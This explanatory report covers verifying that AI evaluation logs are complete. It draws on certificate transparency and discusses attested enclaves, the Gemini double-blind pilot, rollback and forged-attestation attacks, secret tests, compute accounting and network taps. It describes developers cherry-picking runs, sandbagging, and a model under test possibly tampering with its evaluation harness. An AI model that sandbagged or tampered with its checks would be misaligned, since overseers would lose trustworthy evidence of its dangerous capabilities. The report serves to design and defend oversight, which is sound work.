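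Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that this certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's own records. Nobody could tell from those records how many other certificates were missing, so his firm, Fox-IT, looked at requests from outside. Browsers of the time usually checked whether a certificate was still valid by sending its serial number to the issuing authority. A burst of requests with an unknown serial number suggested that somebody was using an unrecorded certificate, although some software never made this check.

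*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the firm's final report, found that the intruder had tampered with logs kept on the compromised servers. Suspicious entries could still hint at what had happened, but their absence was inconclusive. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and did not consider the list complete.

The breach helped to prompt Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs whose Merkle trees appeared in the previous section. Laurie and colleagues designed it so that authorities would have a strong reason to log every certificate:

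1. The authority submits a certificate to a log, usually just before issuing it. The log's operator immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period.
2. The website presents this promise to visitors' browsers along with the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without a valid promise.
4. The owners of websites watch the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

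If a log operator signs a promise to include a certificate and then leaves it out, the signed promise is evidence that the operator broke it. Browsers also don't rely on a single operator. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate typically carries promises from two logs if it is valid for up to 180 days, or three if it is valid for longer, and at least two different operators must run those logs.

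The browser checks only certificates that somebody tries to use, not every certificate issued. Chrome's policy doesn't treat issuing an unlogged certificate as a violation, because the certificate won't work in Chrome. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, let customers opt out of logging until June 2026.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has since tightened the requirement. From 15 June 2026, authorities must log a preliminary version of every website certificate before issuing the final one, or risk losing Chrome's trust. That wouldn't deter an intruder like the one at DigiNotar, but Chrome would still reject the intruder's unlogged certificates. However, a copy of Chrome that has received no updates for 70 days stops checking for the promises.

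### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A certificate can sit in a public log for months before anyone objects. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Millions of devices use a public service at that address to translate website names into numerical addresses. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the address by mistake.

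The unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare operates certificate logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that these alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses and that the company's filters couldn't handle the number of legitimate certificates. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains. Two outsiders reported the problem, but staff misjudged both reports and acted only after a message to a public mailing list.

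Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates, but it called their discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most software that uses Cloudflare's address service doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs and they would still have worked in any software that trusted Fina.

An evaluation log should have a named reader and a limit on how much that person has to read. A regulator that receives 50,000 entries a month from each developer could easily miss an alarming one.

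### Why the same rule doesn't work for test runs

An attacker must present a false certificate to a browser to gain anything from it, and the browser can then require proof that the certificate was logged. A developer, however, benefits from hiding a bad test result, so nobody has a chance to reject it for being unlogged.

A regulator could still do as browsers do and accept only logged results. This would stop a developer from quoting a lucky score that has no start entry or transcript, but it would affect only the results that the developer wants the regulator to accept. If eight of twelve runs cross the danger threshold and four stay below it, a developer that can log runs afterwards will log only the four. The regulator will then hold four genuine, favourable results, and the rule will not have required the developer to disclose the other eight.

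Monitoring the log is also less useful for evaluations than for certificates. Cloudflare could recognise a bad certificate because it knew which ones it had requested. Someone checking an evaluation log for missing runs has no list of runs to compare it with. A timestamped plan provides only the runs that the developer announced.

The browsers' approach works for things that a developer has to show. A released model is public, so a regulator could block a release unless the log contains a run of every required test on that exact model. Each test would then have at least one entry, but the rule wouldn't limit how many other runs the developer performed first.

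### Rehearsing off the record

Requiring a start entry before the first question prevents a developer from choosing which runs to log after finishing them. The developer can still *rehearse* by testing its variants without logging anything, choosing one, and then logging a new run of it. How much the developer gains by rehearsing depends on why the variants' scores differ.

The 27 variants from the first section each have a true pass rate of 50% on a 200-question test, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The best rehearsal will score about 57% on average. That high score is due to chance, so if the developer logs a fresh run of the same variant, its expected score is 50% and the rehearsals wasted computing time.

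Now suppose the variants really do differ, with true pass rates that follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The spread of the observed scores comes from both sources:

√(3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.6 points

The best of 27 rehearsals will be about 2.0 times this above the average, or 9.2 points. The expected share of that lead that reflects a real difference is

3² / (3² + 3.5²) ≈ 42%

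The chosen variant therefore keeps, on average, about 3.9 of its 9.2 points in the developer's logged run, scoring about 54% compared with about 59% in rehearsal.

| Spread of true pass rates | Rehearsals of each variant | Best variant's lead in rehearsal | Expected lead in the logged run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 7.0 points | 0 points |
| 3 points | 1 | 9.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 3 points | 10 | 6.4 points | 5.6 points |
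| 6 points | 1 | 13.9 points | 10.4 points |

Rehearsing each variant ten times makes the best lead look smaller, because an average of ten scores contains less luck. It also makes the choice more accurate, so the developer keeps more of the lead, but it takes 270 unlogged runs. Averaging several logged runs gives a more precise estimate of the chosen variant's score but doesn't remove the developer's advantage.

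Whether this misleads anyone depends on what the variants are. If they are 27 different models and the developer releases the one it chose, users get a model that really is about 4 points better. A reader may still want to know about the other 26.

Unlogged rehearsals are more worrying when the variants are 27 sets of instructions for the same model on a test of dangerous capabilities, because the developer then wants the instructions that make the model look least capable. If the average true pass rate and the threshold for extra safeguards are both 50%, the lowest rehearsal will score about 41%, and the logged run with the same instructions will score about 46%. The logged run has roughly a four in five chance of staying below the threshold, compared with about even odds for instructions chosen at random. People who want to misuse the model will look for the instructions that work best,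 so the logged score understates the danger even though every entry in the log is true.

### Seeds from the verifier

The calculation assumes that the logged run is a fresh draw. A developer may be able to get around this by choosing the *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. The seed might determine which 200 questions a run takes from a larger bank, their order, and the random choices in the model's answers. If the same seed always produces the same result, the developer can try 27 seeds on one variant, find one that gives 57%, and log a run with that seed. The logged run will also score 57%, including all 7 points gained by luck.

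The verifier can prevent this by supplying the seed. The harness first writes the start entry, including the hashes of the model and the instructions, and sends the log's latest hash to the verifier, which then replies with a new random seed. If the verifier sent the seed first, the developer could try it on all 27 variants and log only the one that did best.

A late seed also makes it harder to pass off an old run as a new one. Without it, a developer could write a start entry today and then fill in the answers from a run last week that happened to score well. If the seed selects different questions, those answers won't match them. The verifier should keep its own list of the seeds it has issued, because each new seed gives the developer another attempt, even if the developer says the previous run crashed.

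Seeds remove luck that the developer could otherwise choose in advance, but they don't remove real differences between variants. In the example with a 3-point spread, the chosen variant keeps its 3.9 points.

A seed does not guarantee a single attempt either. Large models often give different answers even with the same seed, so a developer could run the evaluation with that seed on ten machines at once and log only the result it prefers. A deadline that allows just enough time for one run would prevent ten attempts in a row, but not ten in parallel.

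## Running evaluations in attested hardware

In the experiment with aider, a program that falsified its own record still produced a valid hash chain. An evaluation log has the same weakness, because the developer controls the harness that writes it. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the program. A verifier can use this statement to check which harness ran, on which model and with what result, without seeing the model or trusting the developer's staff.

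### Attestation step by step

An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, provided the hardware's security has not been broken. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want to keep the companies' staff away from their data. In an evaluation, the verifier also needs protection from the developer, which may own the machine.

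*Attestation* is a statement signed by hardware that identifies the code, and optionally the data, that ran in an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the mechanism in detail. Adapted to an evaluation run, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
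2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the harness. Engineers call these hashes *measurements*.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving encrypted messages.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the enclave's new public key and the random number.
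5. The verifier checks the report.
6. The developer sends the model and the verifier sends the test, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave hashes each one.
7. The harness performs the run, and the processor signs a final report containing the model hash, the test hash, the run number and the result.

In step 5, the verifier makes three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes for a system that helps review grant applications. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurements must match software that the verifier has approved, and the random number must be the one just sent, so that the developer can't reuse an old report. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a processor and a graphics chip (GPU) together took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations.

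A measurement is only a hash, so the verifier has to know which software produces it. The best way to establish this is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical file. If the harness has been substituted, one honest person can expose it by compiling the source and getting a different hash. Outsiders can't check the lowest layers this way because the manufacturer keeps their code secret, so they have to trust it. They already trust the manufacturer for the signature, so this adds little risk.

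The measurements describe the software as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues note that if an enclave allows remote login, an administrator could change the code after the processor has signed the report. The approved software therefore has to prevent changes after loading. They also speculate that an enclave would halt if an AI model under test tampered with its harness. Start-up measurements wouldn't detect that tampering, so the software would have to keep checking itself during the run.

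### What an attested run proves

The final report proves that the run happened as recorded, so a developer can't log an invented run, test a weaker model under the same name, or report a score that the harness didn't produce. Bicakci adds that attestation doesn't show that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct.

Attestation also makes the earlier logging rules easier to enforce. The harness can log the outcome and wait for the witnesses' signatures before it shows anyone the score. The developer can still stop a run, because whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, but must do so without knowing the score. The developer might learn a little from how long the run takes, since refusals are usually shorter than full answers.

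The verifier can also encrypt its seed so that only one attested enclave can decrypt it, which stops the developer from trying that seed on several machines at once.

However, attestation cannot prove that there were no other runs. A processor signs reports about its own enclaves and has no information about other machines. The developer could run the evaluation on an ordinary server before its one attested run, so the proof by Zhao and colleagues still applies.

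### A small model on Amazon's enclaves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype built at the University of Cambridge. An auditor and a developer each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave, which runs the test, publishes the result and the attestation in a public log, and shuts down. Once the model is released, a user can also receive an attestation with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

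The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers *quantised* the model, storing each of its numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, some meant to provoke toxic answers). They repeated the tests on ordinary processors (CPUs) and on a GPU, where the model ran at 16 bits.

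| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores ($5.80 against $2.61), and the ordinary CPU cost about 21.7 times as much as the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The paper's conclusion gives 21.7 as the enclave's cost relative to the GPU, but by the paper's own prices the ratio is about 48.

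The enclave itself accounts for little of this overhead. It was only 10% slower than the ordinary CPU with four cores, and it cost twice as much mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave part of it to the host. The lack of a GPU added much more time and cost. A test that produces a million tokens would take more than six days and $58 in the enclave, compared with about 80 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

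The three CPU setups gave similar scores. With 500 questions and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A 4-point spread in MMLU accuracy is therefore not surprising, even though the paper lists a single fixed seed for all the tasks.

The gap of 7.5 points between the enclave and the GPU matters more. It probably comes mostly from quantisation, although the context length also differed. In a test for dangerous abilities, a quantised model could stay below a threshold that the released model crosses. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave quantise the model and attest that the quantised version came from the full one. This does not prove that the two are equally capable, so a verifier should insist on testing the weights that the developer will release.

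The published protocol also has an easily fixed gap. The text describes an attestation that binds the result to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result unsigned. Somebody who relays the attestation and the result to the log might then attach a different score to a genuine attestation. Bicakci's design avoids this by having the enclave sign the output together with the hashes of the input, the model and the scoring rules.

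### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the same model with its own prompts.

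The main aim was secrecy. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU and a processor that supports TDX, Intel's enclave technology. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had rehearsed with PySyft in 2024, but OpenMined explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the rehearsal used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

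Each party asks the enclave for an attestation, uploads its code and confidential files, and reviews the other party's code. The parties agree in advance who will receive the result. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.

This approval step helps show that a record is complete, although the pilot was not designed for that. An evaluator that has to approve every computation can keep its own list of them, and the developer can't remove items from it. If the developer switches off the enclave halfway through a run, the evaluator still knows that it approved the run and never received a result. The prompts were secret, so Google couldn't rehearse on them elsewhere. The list doesn't cover other tests that Google runs on its own copy of the model.

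Reviewing code is difficult when both sides have trade secrets in it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The pilot didn't fully achieve this, because some of the code remained closed to inspection. Rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation, but a stricter verifier might not, because hidden code could in principle treat the model under test differently from the model customers use.

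In the pilot, Google built the model, operated the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The enclave's operating system has public source code, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds because they require private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. A verifier of safety tests should check the chip makers' signatures itself.

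They cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead and did not measure it in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. Nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned how the test worked without learning how Gemini performed.

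Doing the same for the largest models will be harder. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), published five months before the pilot results, calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves because of memory limits and slow performance. The pilot weakens that objection for a model that fits on one GPU. The biggest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next milestone. Ordinary customers can't easily get attested answers yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large online services for using AI models, offers them.

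### Restarting an enclave from an old state

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a harness that needs a record of earlier runs encrypts its log and saves it on the host's disk. The host can't read or edit the file, but it can keep old copies.

Suppose a developer copies the encrypted file after run 3. Run 4 then scores 58%, over the danger threshold. The developer shuts down the enclave, restores the old file and restarts the enclave. The enclave reads a file that it encrypted itself, with a valid hash chain and three runs, and numbers the next run 4. This is a *rollback*, and the enclave's own checks can't detect it, because the old file was correct when the enclave saved it.

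The usual protection is a *monotonic counter*, a number that can only go up, kept somewhere that the host can't reset. If each start and each outcome adds one, the counter stands at 6 after three runs. Run 4 then goes as follows:

1. The enclave saves its log with the start entry and the label 7, raises the counter to 7, and sends the first question.
2. After the last question, it saves the log with the outcome and the label 8, raises the counter to 8, and only then releases the score.
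3. If the developer now puts back the file with the label 6, the restarted enclave compares it with the counter, which stands at 8, and refuses to continue.

The enclave saves the file before raising the counter. In the reverse order, a power cut between the two steps would leave an honest developer with no file that matched the counter. Saving first means a power cut can leave a file labelled 8 and a counter at 7, but the enclave can safely accept a file that is one step ahead and raise the counter to match. Before the counter is raised, a dishonest developer could go back to file 7 and lose the outcome, but they wouldn't have seen the score, and the start entry would still be there.

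The counter also has to stop a developer from starting two enclaves from the same file. Both would try to raise it from 6 to 7, and it should let only one succeed.

A small security chip in the server can hold the counter, but the developer may own the server and could replace the chip. The witnesses described earlier are a better place for it because they already store the latest size of the log. Before each run, the enclave sends them a new random number and requests the current tree head. It does not start if its own log is smaller than the size they have stored, or if the reply doesn't include the random number, which would mean the host had passed on an old reply. An enclave that starts with an empty disk must make the same check, or the developer could erase the record of earlier runs by deleting the log file.

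The Cambridge prototype keeps nothing on disk and uses a new enclave for every audit, so it has no file to roll back. A host could still cheat if it were able to save a snapshot of the enclave's live memory just after the auditor uploaded the test. It could then resume from the snapshot ten times and publish the best of the ten sets of answers. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks in the attacks they consider, but their published protocols omit the measures against replay. The protection therefore depends on the hardware, which should stop a host from restoring old memory.

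### Weights that work only inside logging enclaves

All these measures depend on the developer choosing to use the enclave. A stronger design would make the model unusable anywhere else. Trask and colleagues already have each party release its data, including the weights, only after checking the attestation. One could turn this into a rule for every run:

1. At the end of training, the developer encrypts the weights with a key that nobody in the company holds. Several outside organisations each keep a share of it.
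2. To begin a run, an enclave sends its attestation to these key holders. They check that it contains the approved harness and write the request in their own records.
3. They send their shares of the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The harness logs a start entry, waits for the witnesses' signatures, decrypts the weights and performs the run.
5. It logs the outcome, releases the score, erases the key and the weights, and shuts down.

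If this worked, the key holders would have an independent record of every run. For example, if they released the key twelve times, there should be twelve start entries, and a missing entry would be obvious. The proof by Zhao and colleagues would no longer apply, provided that the hardware, the harness and enough of the key holders were trustworthy.

The rule would also have to cover ordinary use of the model. Otherwise the developer could test the model by typing the test questions into its own chat service. The enclaves that serve customers would need to log a hash of each request so that the verifier could search for test questions later. Even then, the search would miss any questions the developer had reworded.

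The bigger problem is that the developer had the weights in unencrypted form during training, and encrypting one copy doesn't encrypt any others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single ordinary drive. The developer can't prove that it hasn't kept another copy. With a second copy, it could do a thirteenth run on an ordinary server, and the key holders' records and the log would both still show twelve.

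Training the model in enclaves from the first step would prevent this, because no unencrypted copy would exist. Training this way would require thousands of linked chips, while the Gemini pilot used one GPU, and engineers could not inspect the weights when something went wrong. The developer could still train a second copy outside the enclaves with the same code and data, but for a large model that would be very expensive and much harder to hide than an extra test.

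Sealed weights are more useful against people who have never had the unencrypted model. An outside laboratory, contractor or cloud company that received only the encrypted file could use it only in enclaves that log every run, so the developer and the verifier could count them. The same applies to employees without access to the original weights. They couldn't run a quick trial off the record, which would prevent many of the innocent omissions that make records incomplete.

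### Forged attestations

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks can defeat enclave hardware. Several of these attacks use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. One of them, WireTap, was disclosed in September 2025 and took less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers obtained a processor's signing key and used it to forge attestation reports that passed Intel's own verification software.

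A month later, TEE.fail extended the method to newer servers. It extracted signing keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025) and showed that an attacker could use them to run AI software outside any enclave while passing Nvidia's check. A developer with such a key could sign a report for any model, test and score without running the test.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device from $159 of parts that makes a processor accept old memory contents as current. This resembles a rollback, but it happens while the enclave is running. On Intel's TDX, the technology used in the Gemini pilot, they could make a machine running unapproved software produce a valid report for approved software. An attack called Mior, made public in November 2026, did much the same on an AMD processor. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue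 Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior needs control of the server's basic software and an add-on card, but no device attached to the memory.

The chip makers have responded differently to physical and software attacks. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media neither planned to fix it. Both companies consider attacks that need physical access to be outside what these products are meant to stop. AMD, however, treated Mior as a flaw to repair. It listed new enclave firmware dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December.

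Excluding physical attacks is a poor fit for safety evaluations, though it may be reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers. A developer that runs its own data centre has physical access every day. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that an attacker using their device needs brief physical access only once and can do the rest in software.

The connection to the enclave can be a weak point even when the chip is sound. Attestation identifies the software but not the particular machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that exploit this. A client checks a genuine enclave but sends its encrypted data to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. An evaluator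 could lose its secret test questions this way.

As precautions, the verifier can choose a data centre that the developer doesn't control and refuse reports from processors with outdated firmware. It should also have each report timestamped immediately, so that someone who later extracts a key can't backdate a forgery. Schnabl and colleagues suggest performing the audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions. The plan should count the audit on each enclave as a separate run, because the scores will differ.

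Even with these weaknesses, an attested run is better evidence than an ordinary log entry, which one person can falsify with a text editor. Forging an attestation takes equipment or specialist skills, and probably several employees who knowingly take part.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A developer could avoid trusted hardware by publishing a zero-knowledge proof that a model with a certain hash gets a certain score on a certain test. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the attacks on chips would not matter. But Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that such proofs remain "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents enclaves as the alternative that takes less computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe the proofs as orders of magnitude slower. If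 producing one took 1,000 times as long as the run itself, the proof for a test that takes 80 minutes on a GPU would take about eight weeks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) argues that the proofs would also have to connect efficiently with proofs about other stages of the work, such as training.

Reducing the computation needed for proofs would not solve the problem of unlogged runs. The developer could still run the model ten times without proofs, look at the scores, and then generate a proof for only the run it prefers.

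## Finding unlogged runs through records the developer does not write

A developer can run a test on an ordinary server without changing its plan, log or attestations. The proof by Zhao and colleagues implies that the verifier can then rule out a bad run only by using a trace that somebody else controls. Such traces can come from whoever holds the test questions, from monitoring computing power, and from the bills, job queues and memories that a run leaves behind.

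### Tests that only the verifier holds

If only the verifier has the test questions, the developer can't start a run without asking for them, and the verifier can count the requests. Suppose the verifier keeps 3,000 secret questions and supplies 200 for each run. If the developer asks twelve times and logs eleven runs, one run is missing from the log. The count includes crashed and aborted runs, because the verifier supplies the questions before each run starts.

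This works only while the questions are new to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can copy the questions as they arrive and reuse them without asking. A bank of 3,000 questions therefore lasts fifteen runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, and compares them with the test sites that regulators operate for food, medical devices and car emissions. The Gemini pilot used an enclave for the same purpose.

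A verifier could instead publish the questions and keep only the grader (the answer key or scoring program) private. This is more convenient but much weaker, because the developer can do ten runs, grade them itself and submit only the best. On a 200-question test with a pass rate of 50%, the best of ten runs scores about 5.4 points too high on average. If the developer's grader agrees with the official one on 95% of answers, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. The developer then keeps nine-tenths of the gain, about 4.9 points.

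The verifier also needs to know which model answered, since a developer could submit a weaker variant. An attested enclave solves this. Where there is no enclave, Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures that would show whether the audited model is the one customers use.

### Practising on similar questions

The verifier counts only runs of its own test. A developer can write other questions on the same subjects, try 27 sets of instructions on them, and choose the set that makes the model look least capable. If the developer then asks the verifier for questions once, the verifier will correctly count one run.

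The value of this practice depends on how closely the two tests agree. In the earlier example, a developer that rehearsed 27 variants once each on the real test kept an advantage of 3.9 points in its logged run. If it has to rehearse on its own questions instead, and the variants' true pass rates on the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, it keeps 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it keeps about 1.2. A verifier can lower the correlation by using unusual questions, but if those questions have little to do with real misuse, the test becomes poor evidence of danger.

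Practice can also change the model. A developer could train it on similar questions to raise its score, or train it to fail tests of dangerous abilities, which is a form of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). An auditor who only sends questions and reads answers may not notice sandbagging, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to investigate it only in longer audits with access to the model's internals.

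A secret test is still the easiest way to get an exact count, as long as nobody overstates the claim. The verifier can show that the model took the verifier's test once, but not that the developer tested the model only once.

### How little computing power a test needs

Every run uses chips, no matter who wrote the questions. *Compute accounting* means tracking how a company uses its computing power to check that it did what it described. This is a promising way to find a large hidden training run, which would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but tests are far smaller.

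To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, meaning each of its stored numbers that takes part in the calculation. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the operations add up as follows:

- one token: 2 × 10¹¹
- one task of a million tokens: 2 × 10¹⁷
- a test of 1,000 such tasks: 2 × 10²⁰

A very large training run might take 10²⁶ operations, so the whole test needs two millionths of that. If the accounts for a training run of this size are accurate to within 1%, up to 10²⁴ operations could be unexplained, enough for 5,000 such tests. This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to process long texts, but even if that made the test take ten times as many operations, 500 tests could still go unnoticed.

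These are the kind of long tasks that companies give to AI agents. A test of 200 questions with 1,000-token answers takes only 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so 25 million runs of it could be hidden in the same gap.

Accounting for computing time works better when the total is small. On an outside laboratory's only server, with eight H100 chips working at a fifth of their peak speed, the long test would take about 35 hours and the short test 25 seconds. A one per cent error in a month's accounting is about 7 hours, so a hidden run of the long test would stand out, but about a thousand runs of the short test could go unnoticed. A large developer could keep its test machines separate and account for them alone, but it could still perform a run on one of its other machines.

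Unexplained computing time doesn't prove cheating. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company with gaps in its accounts may be misleading its auditors, or may not fully understand its own activities.

### Tapping the data centre's network

A more detailed record would cover individual computations instead of totals. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes one in a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The design is meant for an agreement between rival states such as the US and China, but a developer and a verifier could use it as follows:

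1. The developer arranges its chips in groups of a few hundred, each with a monitored connection to the outside. A *network tap*, a simple device that copies passing data, sits on that connection.
2. The tap hashes the data going in and out, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The developer gets a copy of the tap's signal and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
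3. The developer keeps the original data and lists what each stretch of hashes covers, such as a file download or the answer to a prompt.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must load the matching data into a few isolated computers inside the data centre.
5. There are at least three of these computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes and repeats the model's calculation.
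6. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict and nothing else.

A developer that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, or the computers give different results from each other, an investigation follows.

With taps in place, the verifier would store hashes of an unlogged run's questions and answers as the run happened. The verifier couldn't read the text from the hashes, but could use them to check any data the developer handed over. Suppose an engineer reveals a year later that a bad run took place on one group of chips on the evening of 14 March. The verifier can demand the data for those hours, and the developer must either hand over the run or fail the check. Without such a tip, the verifier would find the run only by chance. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day,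 so a test of 1,000 questions would account for one request in 17 million.

Unlike an enclave, this design doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Here both sides need to trust only physical parts without any logic, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light. Either side can inspect these under a microscope.

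### What the taps depend on

The draft assumes that guards, cameras and sensors watch the data centre, and that inspectors check the equipment at random. It also assumes that anyone who cheats wants to stay hidden. They then have no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. For example, if hiding a bad run is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion.

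Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because chips round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. The computers that check the work need the exact weights and details of the chip type, the software versions, how the developer divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. One reader of the draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent an exact match, but later conceded that this is less of a problem for running a finished model than for training one. The objection therefore has limited force for evaluations, which only run finished models.

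False alarms are a bigger worry, because a mismatch could come from a hidden run, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure for telling these apart, but the draft doesn't include one. Readers added that a patient cheater could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

The taps also cover only the data centres that have them. A developer could rent servers elsewhere, and would be more tempted to if monitoring slowed its work. Some readers would rather begin with cheaper signals that cloud companies already collect. These might distinguish training from ordinary use, but they wouldn't reveal hidden tests, because running a test uses the same kind of computation as answering customers.

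Hidden tests are also hard to detect because they need little communication. A developer might try to bypass the taps through radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more practical to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would seriously hamper secret sales of AI services. But at one kilobit per second, a developer could send in 200 questions of 500 bytes each in about 13 minutes, and a score between 0 and 200 fits in a single byte. The draft's optional checks on the chips' memory and workload might still reveal the computing time.

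The complete system doesn't exist yet, although network taps are ordinary commercial products. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. The version for rival parties still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it. The draft's open questions include how to install and power the taps securely, and what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is researching taps and memory checks. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

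### Job queues, bills and colleagues

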